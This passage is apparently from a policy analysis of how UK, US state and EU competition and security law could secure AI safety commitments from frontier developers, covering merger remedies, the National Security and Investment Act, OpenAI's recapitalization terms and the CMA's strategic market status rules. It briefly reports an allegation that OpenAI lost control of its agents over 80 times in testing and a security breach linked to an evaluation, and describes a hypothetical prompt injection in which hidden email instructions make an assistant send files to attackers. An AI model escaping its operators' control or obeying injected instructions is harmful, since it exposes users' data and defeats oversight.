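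If the list included a consideration such as "the safe development of advanced AI", a minister could accept undertakings on all four example commitments without having to justify them as protecting competition. The deal would still have to qualify as a merger, so the power would not have covered Microsoft's influence over OpenAI either. The minister would also have to conclude that the merger itself was likely to operate against the public interest, which would be hard if the developer was just as careless before the takeover. *Padfield* applies to ministers too, so they could not use a safety consideration to extract an unrelated promise, such as one to build a data centre in Wales.

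A minister can also allow a harmful merger on public interest grounds, as the 2008 case shows. A cloud company might argue that only its money and security staff could make a struggling developer safe.

Parliament could instead write a safety purpose into the CMA's powers. It did something similar for energy. Under section 73 of the Enterprise Act, as amended by the Energy Act 2023, the CMA may accept undertakings where a merger would prejudice certain functions of the Gas and Electricity Markets Authority, the energy regulator. The regulator compares network companies, and each merger leaves it with fewer to compare. Before accepting undertakings, the CMA must request and consider the regulator's opinion. An AI version could require the CMA to consult the AI Security Institute in the same way, which would supply the technical judgment the CMA lacks.

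### The National Security and Investment Act

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can already review AI acquisitions for risks to national security, and block them or attach conditions. AI is one of 17 sensitive areas in which a buyer must notify the government and wait for clearance before taking more than 25% of a company's shares or votes.

The 2021 regulations limited the area to companies working in the UK on AI that identifies or tracks people, objects or events, on advanced robotics, or on AI for cyber security. A frontier developer with a British research office and a model that finds software flaws would probably be covered. Ministers can also call in deals outside the 17 areas, including those that give a buyer only material influence and those for foreign companies that supply customers in the UK. They have six months from learning of such a deal, within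 an overall limit of five years, which is much longer than the CMA's four months. However, the Act does not cover deals completed before 12 November 2020, such as Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI.

The government has used the Act to change how a company is run. In January 2024 it imposed conditions on Vodafone's relationship with e&, a telecoms group from the United Arab Emirates that held about 15% of Vodafone's shares. Vodafone had to set up a committee to oversee its work affecting national security. Ministers also have more freedom than the CMA, because judges are reluctant to second-guess a government's assessment of security risks. In December 2022 ministers ordered the investment company LetterOne to sell a broadband business. LetterOne brought the first court challenge to an order under the Act, and the High Court rejected it in November 2024.

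In the hypothetical takeover, ministers could most easily justify a condition on model weights. If the buyer planned to store them in data centres in a dozen countries, the deal would make theft by a hostile state more likely. The same risk could justify a duty to report security incidents. Ministers might also require the AI Security Institute to test the model for dangerous cyber abilities before the buyer put it on its cloud, because more people could then misuse it.

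The conditions must be necessary and proportionate to a risk that comes from the acquisition. A model that can help make a biological weapon is dangerous whoever owns the developer, so a promise to halt at a set danger level would be hard to justify unless the new owner was likely to continue where the old one would have stopped. The power also cannot be used on a developer that nobody is buying. Ministers would have political reasons for caution too, since the most likely buyers are American and Britain depends on American companies for its frontier models.

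### The attorneys general and OpenAI

Two American officials obtained safety terms in a corporate deal because safety fell within the purpose of the law they enforced. OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2024 it planned to become an ordinary for-profit company that the non-profit no longer controlled. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of non-profits. On paper, OpenAI's beneficiaries include all of humanity, because its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone.

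Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, acted under a state law on the supervision of charities and their assets. After the two officials intervened, OpenAI dropped the plan to remove the non-profit from control. They then spent months negotiating the details, and in October 2025 both agreed not to object. The California Department of Justice (2025) recorded its terms in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The main ones on safety, several of which Delaware also secured, are:

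- When the directors of the new corporation decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- A safety and security committee of the non-profit's board has an effective right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security. It can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the corporation's board but may attend all its meetings.
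- The corporation reports publicly every year on its progress towards the mission, and its senior staff are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
- The non-profit gives 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control or to a change in the corporation's mission.

These terms go well beyond what the CMA could have asked for, since no UK merger remedy could tell directors to ignore shareholders when they decide on safety. But none of the terms is as specific as the four example commitments. OpenAI did not agree to outside testing, a deadline for reporting incidents or a stated standard of security. The committee's power to stop a release comes closest to a promise to halt, but the committee decides case by case, and the memorandum sets no danger level at which it must act.

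The timing gave the officials leverage, because OpenAI needed the new structure to raise money and the Japanese investor SoftBank had made part of its promised investment conditional on it. OpenAI therefore had good reason to accept California's terms rather than challenge them. These included keeping its headquarters in the state, a concession that Bonta announced alongside the safety terms in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Keeping the headquarters nearby may make a charity easier to supervise, but the memorandum is mostly about jobs and tax revenue on this point. A British regulator that asked for as much would invite a challenge under *Padfield*.

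Critics doubted from the start that the terms would change much. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. The two boards had mostly the same members. The critics' coalition Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) and judged the result much better than OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to the charity's mission.

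The record since then is mixed. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in a September update that Kolter had testified, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no resistance. This is better evidence than most safety promises have behind them, but the dates of the requests and the reasons for them are not public. The coalition found no public sign that the non-profit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. On 9 September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the non-profit's board, meeting a deadline in the agreement about six weeks early. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum, since only two of the 11 directors were not also on the corporation's board.

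A power to stop releases would not by itself have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the models involved were still in testing. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June, more than three weeks before the company disclosed the attack, but advised that they did not need to stop it. Nobody outside the company knows whether they told the committee.

Both attorneys general later returned to OpenAI with subpoenas. Bonta announced California's at the end of September in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Delaware had served its own by early November, according to Baker (2026) in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. California sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other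 Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and answered subpoenas with little more than published material.

Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

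California sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, although it had a signed agreement with OpenAI and could have taken disputes about it to a San Francisco court. The agreement leaves most safety decisions to OpenAI's own committee, so a breach would be hard to prove from outside. The laws California used also apply to ordinary companies, so it could bring the same kind of case against Google or Meta, which have no charitable mission to protect.

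## Strategic market status and the rules the CMA can write

Part 1 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, in force since 1 January 2025, lets the CMA write rules for a very large company even if it has made no acquisitions and broken no law. Merger control, by contrast, gives the CMA power over a company only while there is a deal to review. Under the Act, the CMA first designates a company as having strategic market status (SMS) in a particular digital activity, such as internet search. It may then impose conduct requirements, which are binding rules on how the company behaves in that activity.

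These rules would suit AI safety in some ways, because the CMA writes them in advance, for one company at a time, and can revise them when the technology changes. Its first rule already governs how Google trains some of its AI models. But Parliament fixed the lists of aims a rule may pursue and kinds of rule the CMA may write, and neither list includes the dangers of AI.

### The test for designation

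A digital activity is providing a service over the internet, providing digital content, or doing anything else for the purposes of either. The company need not charge for the service, so a free chatbot counts. Training a model to run the chatbot would probably count too.

The CMA may designate a company only if it meets four conditions:

- Size. The company's group has a yearly turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or more than £1 billion in the UK. Ministers can change these figures.
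- A link with the UK. For example, the activity has a significant number of UK users.
- Market power. The company has "substantial and entrenched" market power in the activity. The CMA must look at least five years ahead and consider what would probably happen if it did not step in.
- Strategic significance. The company is very large in the activity, many other businesses depend on it, it could extend its power into other activities, or it can strongly influence how other businesses behave. One of these is enough.

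Market power is usually the hardest condition to establish in a young industry, because a company that dominates today may still fail the test if rivals are likely to catch up within five years.

The CMA needs reasonable grounds to open an investigation, must consult the public on its proposed decision, and has nine months to finish. If it misses the deadline, the law treats it as having decided against designation. A designation lasts five years, and the CMA can revisit it at any time.

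Designation requires a company to report certain mergers to the CMA before completing them. It does not imply wrongdoing or by itself change how the company must treat its users. The CMA did not notice Google's consultation rights over Anthropic for about 18 months, and a duty to report can shorten such delays for some of the largest investors.

### The permitted aims and types of rule

Every conduct requirement must serve at least one of three aims:

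- Fair dealing. The company treats users fairly and deals with them on reasonable terms.
- Open choices. Users can choose freely and easily between the company's services and those of others.
- Trust and transparency. Users have the information they need to understand the service and to make properly informed decisions about whether and how to use it.

The requirement must also belong to one of 13 permitted types, a list the CMA calls exhaustive. Five types can oblige a company to trade on fair and reasonable terms, handle complaints effectively, give users clear and accurate information, explain important changes before making them, or present options and default settings fairly. The other eight can stop it from practices such as favouring its own products, tying one product to another, blocking rival products from working with its own, or using data unfairly.

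A rule that passes both tests must still be proportionate. The CMA first states what the rule should achieve, then considers whether it would work and whether it would burden the company more than necessary. It must also consider the likely benefits for consumers and consult the public.

If the CMA suspects a breach, it normally has six months to investigate and can order the company to stop and repair the damage. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, plus daily penalties if the breach continues. The company can challenge a requirement in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which reviews whether it is lawful, much as in merger cases.

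The Act also lets the CMA make pro-competition interventions, which allow broader remedies than conduct requirements. The CMA can use them only where a designated company's activities have an adverse effect on competition, so they are no easier to apply to safety than merger remedies.

### Google search and the mobile platforms

The CMA opened its investigation into Google's search business on 14 January 2025 and designated the company on 10 October, after hearing from more than 80 interested parties. Google handled more than 90% of searches in the UK, according to the CMA's announcement. The CMA could therefore establish market power with little difficulty, but it had to decide how much of Google's AI to treat as part of search.

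The designation included AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the ordinary results, and AI Mode, which answers searches conversationally. The CMA left out the Gemini assistant, Google's competitor to ChatGPT, because it was uncertain how the market would develop. It promised to keep this under review and said it could change its position after a consultation. The distinction may be hard to maintain, because people can ask either AI Mode or Gemini a factual question, and Google announced in May 2026 that it would build AI agents into search.

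Also in October 2025, the CMA designated Apple and Google in mobile platforms, the operating systems and related services through which people use their phones. Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes* records that both companies gave the CMA voluntary commitments in February 2026, which is partly why it has been slower to impose formal rules there. The commitments include a way for developers to request access to functions of Apple's iPhone and iPad software.

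### The publisher requirement

On 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed its first conduct requirement, which protects publishers, meaning anyone who makes content available on the web. Google's crawler, an automated program, collects their pages so that its search engine can list them. Google can also use the pages to train AI models and to "ground" answers, which means looking up material to compose or check a response. Publishers complained that they had too little say over these uses. Disappearing from Google's search results would have seriously harmed most of them, so they were in a poor position to refuse.

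The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* sets out what Google must now do:

- Give publishers effective controls to keep their search content out of the training and grounding of its generative AI. For AI features in search, the grounding controls must work for a whole directory of a website or for a single page.
- Explain publicly how it uses the content, and give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with it in AI features.
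- Take reasonable steps to attribute the content clearly and accurately, with a clear way for the reader to reach the source.
- Refrain from punishing publishers that use the controls, for example by moving them down the ordinary results.

Google must also keep the controls up to date as its AI services change, and it may not get round a publisher's refusal by obtaining the same content elsewhere. Most of the requirement took effect on 3 December 2026. The duty to offer page-level controls takes effect in March 2027, and the whole requirement runs until October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

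The rule extends beyond the designated activity. The notice defines "broader generative AI services" as Google's AI products outside search, including the Gemini assistant, the Vertex AI API for business customers, and the models behind them. The CMA could cover these services without designating Gemini because the rule concerns content that Google gathers *for search*. One of the 13 permitted types of rule lets the CMA stop a company from using a designated service to push people into its other products. On the CMA's reasoning, Google did this when it required publishers who wanted to appear in search to supply content to its AI services as well.

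The publisher rule reaches the training of Gemini, an undesignated model, only because content flows from search into the model. It lets a newspaper withdraw its articles from training but leaves Google free to decide what the resulting model can do. A rule about Gemini's testing or its resistance to misuse would need its own connection to search, and none is obvious.

The rule may also have required less of Google than its reach suggests. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports that Google did not expect to build another control for training because it already offered one, Google-Extended. To that extent, the CMA made an existing voluntary control compulsory and widened it, mainly to cover fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose. Many publishers had warned that Google could otherwise rely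 on fine-tuning when they refused permission for grounding. The CMA rejected other requests, including a special procedure for complaints about attribution, because it had not seen a convincing case for them.

Google must report on its compliance every six months in the first year, after which the CMA will reconsider how often it needs reports. Most voluntary safety commitments receive less scrutiny. However, the rule took effect almost 23 months after the investigation began, and developers release several generations of models in that time.

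Two more rules for Google search followed in June. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) makes Google rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including inside its AI features. The other rule lets users transfer their search data to other companies. Eben, a competition lawyer at the University of Glasgow, notes in *The publishers saga continues in the UK* that the publisher rule is part of a wider trend of competition authorities taking up disputes over AI and content. So far, that trend has produced UK rules about who gains from AI and on what terms.

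### Microsoft's business software and Copilot

The CMA opened its fourth SMS investigation on 14 May 2026, into the software Microsoft sells to organisations. More than 15 million people in the UK use it at work. The CMA defined the products by what they do, and its *Investigation Notice* covers the Copilot features that people use with Word, Excel and the other Office applications.

An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) asked the CMA to cover the AI built into Microsoft's products, and pointed out that many business licences came with Copilot Chat at no extra cost. A rival has to persuade the same customer to pay for a second assistant. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, argued in its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) that the scope, which included Copilot, was too broad.

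On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. The proposal covers operating systems for personal computers and servers, productivity software, security software, and relational databases. The CMA attributes Microsoft's strength to the barriers customers face when they try to switch.

None of those five activities is the supply of AI models as such, but the CMA plans to examine AI before it writes any rules. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the CMA will look at whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools and whether other providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms. The CMA has also connected the case to national policy, saying that the freedom to switch and combine services, "especially AI", mattered increasingly for "resilience and strategic autonomy", as quoted by Ingham (2026) in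 *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*. This language is unusually broad for a competition case, and refers to the danger of depending on a single supplier, which more choice can reduce.

Microsoft replied that all its products, including Copilot, are open and work alongside competing services. In its formal response, it called the proposed scope too broad and objected to treating commercial success as evidence of entrenched power. *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Google and the Open Cloud Coalition supported the designation. Much of their argument was about what Microsoft charges for running its software on rival clouds. The coalition cited an estimate by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that these licensing practices cost the UK public sector about £60 million a year. Google has an interest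 in the outcome because it sells cloud services and a rival assistant.

The CMA published the responses on 2 December and must decide by 13 February 2027 whether to designate Microsoft. If it does, the rules most likely to affect AI would cover bundling, default settings and access for rival assistants. The CMA's rules would bind Microsoft and not OpenAI, but they could affect OpenAI indirectly. For instance, if Microsoft had to give customers accurate information about Copilot's faults, it would need some of that information from whoever supplied the model.

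### Whether OpenAI or Anthropic could meet the test

The CMA has not designated OpenAI or Anthropic, and its four SMS investigations up to June 2026 all concerned Google, Apple or Microsoft. Google is therefore the only leading frontier model developer under the regime, and the CMA designated it for its search engine and phone software.

The two independent developers are unlikely to remain too small for designation for long, if they still are. A company reaches the worldwide threshold with average sales of a little over £2 billion a month, wherever its customers are, so a developer with modest British sales can qualify. Strategic significance should not be difficult to show either, because many businesses build their own products on each company's models.

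Entrenched market power is a much greater obstacle. The best evidence against OpenAI is ChatGPT's dominant share of UK chatbot visits, reported in the Inflection case. That figure is nearly three years old, and a high share of visits does not show that customers would find it hard to leave. Claude's share was far smaller, although website visits are a poor measure of Anthropic's sales to businesses. To designate either company, the CMA would have to predict that its position would last until at least 2031. When the CMA left Gemini out of the search designation, it was deciding what counts as search, not whether any chatbot had market power, but the uncertainty it cited would also make this forecast harder.

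The CMA could define the activity more narrowly, for example as supplying models to software developers, and might find more market power that way. It would need evidence that customers cannot easily move to another model. Long contracts, or software that works properly with only one company's models, would help its case.

Designation does not depend on how dangerous a company's models are. A developer with the most dangerous model in the world and yearly sales of £500 million would be too small to designate. A much larger company would qualify because of its market position, even if the safety risks in that market were slight. Authorities can predict which companies the regime will cover, but any match between those companies and the most dangerous developers will be a coincidence.

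### Testing, incidents, security and a halt

If the CMA designated a frontier developer for its chatbot, the CMA would still have to fit each of the four example commitments to a permitted aim and a permitted type.

Requiring outside testing before release fits the 13 types of rule badly, because none obliges a company to submit its product to an inspector. The nearest is the duty to give users clear, relevant and accurate information. The CMA could argue that a developer's information about its model is reliable only if somebody independent has checked it. That argument might justify a rule to publish the results of independent tests, if the tests concerned something users needed to know. Giving the AI Security Institute confidential access would inform the government but not users.

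The Act lets the CMA require a designated company to perform a specified test or demonstration, and obtain a report from an outside expert, when it needs the information for its work on digital markets. If the CMA had a rule requiring accurate information about a chatbot's error rate, it could use these powers to check the developer's claims. But the powers support enforcement of the permitted rules, and the improper-purpose principle would stop the CMA from using them to search for dangerous abilities unrelated to those rules.

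The CMA can go further on incident reporting, provided that the reports go to users. Under the information type, it could require a developer to tell customers when a fault exposes their data or an agent acts against their instructions. Fair terms might also include a promise to notify business customers within a fixed time. A near miss during internal testing affects no user directly, and a duty to report it to a public authority would not fit any of the types.

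None of the types of requirement the Act allows is suited to securing a model's weights. The ban on using data unfairly covers the company's own use of data, not theft by a foreign state. The CMA could require honest information about security, but a company could comply by admitting that its security is poor.

A promise to halt development at a set danger level most clearly falls outside the types of conduct requirement the CMA can impose. The closest type lets the CMA stop a company from pursuing *other* activities in a way that would materially increase its power in the designated one. On a bold reading, the CMA could use it to stop a search company from training a model that would make its search engine unbeatable. Because the restraint would depend on market power, it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but did nothing for search, though it might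 cover a harmless model that was very good at search. A halt would also leave users with fewer services, which conflicts with the open choices aim and would make the rule hard to defend as proportionate.

Ministers can change the list of permitted types of rule by regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve but which take much less time than a new Act. They could add a type such as "having an independent body test the service for serious risks". Because the power covers only the list of types, a testing rule would still have to promote fair dealing, open choices or trust and transparency, and adding safety as a fourth aim would take new primary legislation. Regulations could therefore make it easier to order tests whose results help users, but would do little for a promise to halt.

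### How much a company must tell its users

Trust and transparency is the most useful of the three aims for safety, and it goes beyond consumer law in some respects. A "user" may be a business, as the publisher rule shows, so the aim protects both a hospital that buys access to a model and a person with a subscription. The CMA does not have to prove that anyone was misled. It can decide in advance what the company must disclose, in what form and how often, and treat a failure to disclose as a breach.

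The publisher rule already contains a small duty of this kind. Google must publish an explanation of the steps it takes to "ensure and measure the factuality" of its AI features in search. The rule sets no minimum level of accuracy, but having to publish its methods gives a company some reason to have good ones. The CMA could write a similar rule about how a chatbot resists attempts to make it reveal private information, or how often an agent takes actions its user did not authorise. It could also use another permitted type of requirement to make the company give notice before replacing a model or relaxing a safeguard, if the change was likely to have a material impact on users.

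Disclosure becomes harder to justify the more the danger falls on people other than the user. Most people can decide whether to use a chatbot to draft letters without knowing whether it could help a stranger make a pathogen. But one can argue that the Act covers such disclosure, because it refers to properly informed decisions about *whether* people use a service and does not limit their reasons to self-interest. Some customers would leave a company they considered reckless, as others refuse to buy from companies that pollute. On this view, the CMA could require a developer to publish its safety policy and say whether it had followed it.

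That argument is reasonable for a short public statement of policy. It is much weaker for detailed results on dangerous abilities, which few users would understand and some might exploit. The CMA would also have to show that enough users cared to make the burden proportionate, and disclosures that only specialists read would do little to help users make the decisions the Act protects.

Even a good disclosure rule leaves the developer and its customers to decide what to do about a danger. If a developer truthfully reports that its model failed a safety test, and people keep using the model because it is cheap and useful, the developer has complied with the rule.

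### Security as a reason to refuse access

The CMA mostly wants designated companies to give others access, so a company in an SMS case can cite safety as an argument against a rule. A phone maker may say that an outside app would expose users to fraud, or a software company may say that a rival's assistant should not read confidential documents. Apple has long argued this way, including against the EU's Digital Markets Act. When the CMA published its plans for mobile platforms in July 2025, Apple said that such rules would undermine the privacy and security its users expected.

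The argument can be sincere and still serve the company's interests. Apple requires every browser on the iPhone in the UK to run on its own browser engine, the software that turns a web page's code into what the user sees, and gives security as a reason. In its 2022 study of mobile phones, the CMA said the evidence did not suggest material differences in overall security between Apple's engine and the alternatives. An authority without its own security specialists will find such claims hard to check, and a company has reason to present every restriction as a protection.

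A designated company can raise the point twice. While the CMA is drafting a rule, the company can argue that the rule would be disproportionate because of the risks it would create. If the CMA later investigates a breach, the company can claim the "countervailing benefits exemption" in section 29. It must convince the CMA that its conduct benefits users of the designated activity, that these benefits outweigh the harm to competition, and that users could not get them without the conduct. The conduct must also be proportionate and must not prevent effective competition. If the CMA is satisfied on all these points, it must close the investigation.

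AI agents will probably bring many such disputes. Suppose that the CMA designates Microsoft and requires it to let rival assistants work with a customer's email and documents as Copilot does. Microsoft refuses one assistant because attackers can hide instructions in an incoming email and make the assistant send files to them. Microsoft would easily meet the first part of the exemption, because the danger is real and threatens its own customers. The case would then depend on whether Microsoft could protect them without refusing access. If it could do so by requiring every assistant, including Copilot, to pass the same published security test, the refusal would be unnecessary and the exemption would fail. The exemption would also fail if Microsoft kept out every rival, however good its security reasons, because that would prevent effective competition.

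A published test of that kind may be the most practical way for the SMS regime to raise safety standards. An assistant's developer would have to meet the standard to reach millions of customers, even though the CMA had never designated that developer. The CMA could approve such a test as the least restrictive way to open the software safely, but it would need to stop Microsoft from setting the test to suit itself. The test would cover only risks to the people whose documents were at stake.

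The exemption has the same limit, because it counts only benefits to users or potential users. If the CMA designated a frontier developer and required it to supply its newest model to rival cloud companies, the developer might hold the model back because criminals could use it to attack power stations. Most of the people this protected would not be the developer's customers, so their safety would not count on its own. The developer could argue that its users need electricity too, but it would do better to raise the danger while the CMA was still consulting, when the CMA could write an exception for dangerous models into the rule.

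## The European Commission's merger and dominance powers

The Commission enforces the AI Act as well as competition law, so it has a safety mandate that the CMA lacks. Its merger powers cover fewer AI deals than the CMA's. In its main AI dominance case so far, it has ordered Meta to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp. EU case law nevertheless offers the strongest legal argument for treating a breach of safety law as a competition problem.

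### A lasting change of control

The EU Merger Regulation applies to "concentrations", meaning deals that bring a lasting change in who controls a company. A buyer has control if it can exercise decisive influence, usually because it holds most of the votes or can veto strategic decisions such as the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers. Material influence, the lowest UK level, is not enough. Under the Commission's guidance, a very important long-term supply contract or loan can help give one company control of another, but only in exceptional cases and together with structural links such as shares. A developer's dependence on one cloud company therefore counts for less under EU law than under UK law.

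The companies must also meet one of two turnover tests. The main test requires combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and EU turnover above €250 million for each of at least two of the companies. The second uses lower figures spread over several member states. A young developer with a famous chatbot but few paying customers meets neither test, and the EU has no share of supply test like the one that let the CMA count visits to Pi.

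When a deal qualifies, the Commission has more leverage than the CMA. The companies must notify the Commission and wait for clearance before they complete the deal, and the Commission has no four-month limit on reviewing a deal they failed to notify. The first review takes 25 working days, and an in-depth investigation can add 90 or more. That delay would hurt a developer that was running out of money. However, the Commission may block a deal or attach conditions only if it would significantly impede effective competition.

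### The Commission's questions about Microsoft and OpenAI

In January 2024, after OpenAI's board crisis, the Commission announced that it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in the company. A spokesperson said in April that it would first have to find a lasting change of control, according to Fortune (2024). On 28 June Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in a speech published by IEU Monitoring (2024) that the Commission had looked at the January 2023 investment, Altman's dismissal and return, and Microsoft's observer seat on the board, and had concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control.

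The speech did not describe the evidence. Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori's *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (2024), a policy brief by Commission staff, called the conclusion preliminary and said that officials were keeping the partnership under close scrutiny.

Vestager also announced that the Commission was still examining the partnership under its antitrust rules, which cover anti-competitive agreements and abuse of dominance. In March it had sent questions to several large companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and TikTok. It now wanted to know whether "certain exclusivity clauses" between Microsoft and OpenAI could harm their competitors. Fortune reported that the Commission was also questioning Microsoft's rivals.

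Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids abuse of dominance, does not require a change of control. The Commission could have argued that Microsoft was using a dominant position in cloud computing or office software to keep OpenAI's models from rivals, but it would have had to prove both the dominance and the harm.

The Commission does not appear to have opened a formal case. The contract changes of January 2025 and April 2026 removed most of the exclusivity. The Commission's questions may have encouraged these changes, but OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to want them. The Commission could in principle still fine Microsoft for past exclusivity, because the limitation period runs for five years after an infringement ends, but it has little left to order Microsoft to change.

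### Inflection and the Illumina judgment

The European Commission (2024) regarded Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team as a concentration. In a statement of 18 September 2024, it explained that Microsoft had obtained everything needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots, while Inflection had moved to a different business. The CMA had reached much the same view of the deal. The higher EU threshold made no difference because Microsoft plainly controlled the business activity that its new employees brought with them.

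Inflection's turnover was too low for the deal to meet the EU merger thresholds, and nobody had notified the deal in any member state. The Commission therefore turned to Article 22 of the Merger Regulation, which lets member states ask it to examine a smaller deal that affects trade between them and threatens competition on their territory. The Commission invited referrals, and seven states sent requests.

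On 3 September 2024, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that the Commission may not encourage or accept merger referrals from national authorities that could not review the deal under their own law (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, *Illumina-Grail merger*, 2024). Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, had bought Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer and had no sales in Europe. The Commission had invited member states to refer the deal and then blocked it.

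According to the law firm Willkie (2024), the Court rejected the idea that Article 22 was a "corrective mechanism" for deals outside the Commission's jurisdiction. Before 2021, only states that could review the deal themselves or had no merger law had made requests under Article 22. All seven states that had made requests about Inflection withdrew them one day before the Commission's deadline for deciding.

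The judgment left the Commission with a narrower way to reach small AI deals. Member states whose laws let their authorities call in mergers below the usual thresholds can still refer such deals to the Commission. In October 2024 it accepted Italy's referral of the chip maker Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares AI chips among different tasks. It cleared the deal that December without conditions.

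Article 102 provides another possible route. In *Towercast* (2023), a dispute between French broadcasting companies, the Court held that an already dominant company can abuse its position by buying a rival in a deal too small for merger control, but only if the purchase substantially impedes competition in its market. Kowalski and colleagues also suggested that a dominant AI company might breach Article 102 by hiring away a competitor's key staff. This theory would have been difficult to use against Microsoft in 2024, because its own chatbot had a tiny share of the market and the Commission did not consider its influence over OpenAI to amount to control.

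### The German findings

German merger law has an influence test similar to the UK's, requiring only "material competitive influence". It can also cover deals with low turnover if the buyer pays more than €400 million and the target has substantial operations in Germany.

The German competition authority applied these tests to OpenAI in November 2023, just before OpenAI's board crisis. The Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* reports that Microsoft had gained material competitive influence in 2019, or in 2021 at the latest. OpenAI did not have substantial operations in Germany until 2023. Microsoft already had its influence by then, and the authority could not assume that the new investment had increased it. The CMA faced a similar timing problem.

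A year later, the authority looked at Inflection. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), the hiring of Inflection's employees and the related agreements amounted to a takeover worth more than €400 million. The deal was not subject to review because too few people in Germany used Pi, Inflection's chatbot.

| Authority | Influence required | Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft and Inflection |
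|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | Material influence | Influence too old to review; no later move to de facto control | A merger, which the CMA cleared |
| Commission | Decisive influence | No lasting control | A concentration, but too small; the referrals lapsed |
| Bundeskartellamt | Material competitive influence | Influence since 2019 or 2021, but too little German business until 2023 | A merger, but too few German users |

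The law firm Noerr reports that Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, proposed lowering the price threshold to €300 million and counting a target's potential future operations in Germany. The second change would matter more for AI, since many developers plan to sell everywhere long before they have customers. It would also leave companies less sure whether they must notify a deal.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, also has a power over large technology companies. Under Section 19a of the country's competition act, it can designate a company as having paramount significance for competition across markets, and then prohibit certain practices by that company. In September 2024, it designated Microsoft for five years (Bundeskartellamt, 2024). The decision covers the whole company, including its AI products, whereas the Digital Markets Act then applied only to Windows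 and LinkedIn. Like strategic market status in the UK, Section 19a governs market conduct and imposes no safety duties.

### The new merger guidelines

The Commission is rewriting its merger guidelines. It published a draft on 30 April 2026, took comments until 26 June, and plans to issue the final text in the last quarter of the year (European Commission, 2026). According to *New era for merger control*, in the October 2026 issue of Financier Worldwide, the final version was still expected later that year.

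The draft Merger Guidelines give more weight to scale, innovation and investment. The European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines* (2026) describes sustainability and resilience as relevant "parameters for competition". According to Cleary Gottlieb (2026), the Commission would be more willing both to accept evidence of a merger's benefits and to challenge deals that entrench dominance or may harm future competition.

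A cloud company buying a developer could use the draft guidelines to argue that its money and security staff would make the models more reliable. The draft's emphasis on resilience might support this argument, but resilience is mainly about whether Europe can keep getting what it needs when supplies fail, which is largely separate from whether a model can help make a weapon. The Commission would also want verifiable evidence that the benefits came from the merger. Guidelines cannot change the Merger Regulation's test, so the Commission would still need to identify harm to competition before it could ask for a condition.

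### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The Commission's dispute with Meta shows how quickly it can use Article 102 when it thinks competition in an AI market is at risk. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy that banned general-purpose AI assistants other than its own from WhatsApp's interface for businesses. The Commission opened an investigation in December and sent Meta its formal objections in February 2026. In March Meta let rival assistants back in for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee equivalent in practice to a ban.

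On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms in force before the ban. Under the legal test set out in the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the company must appear at first sight to have broken competition law, and there must be an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission found that Meta had, at first sight, been dominant in consumer messaging since at least January 2023. If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its yearly turnover, plus daily penalties.

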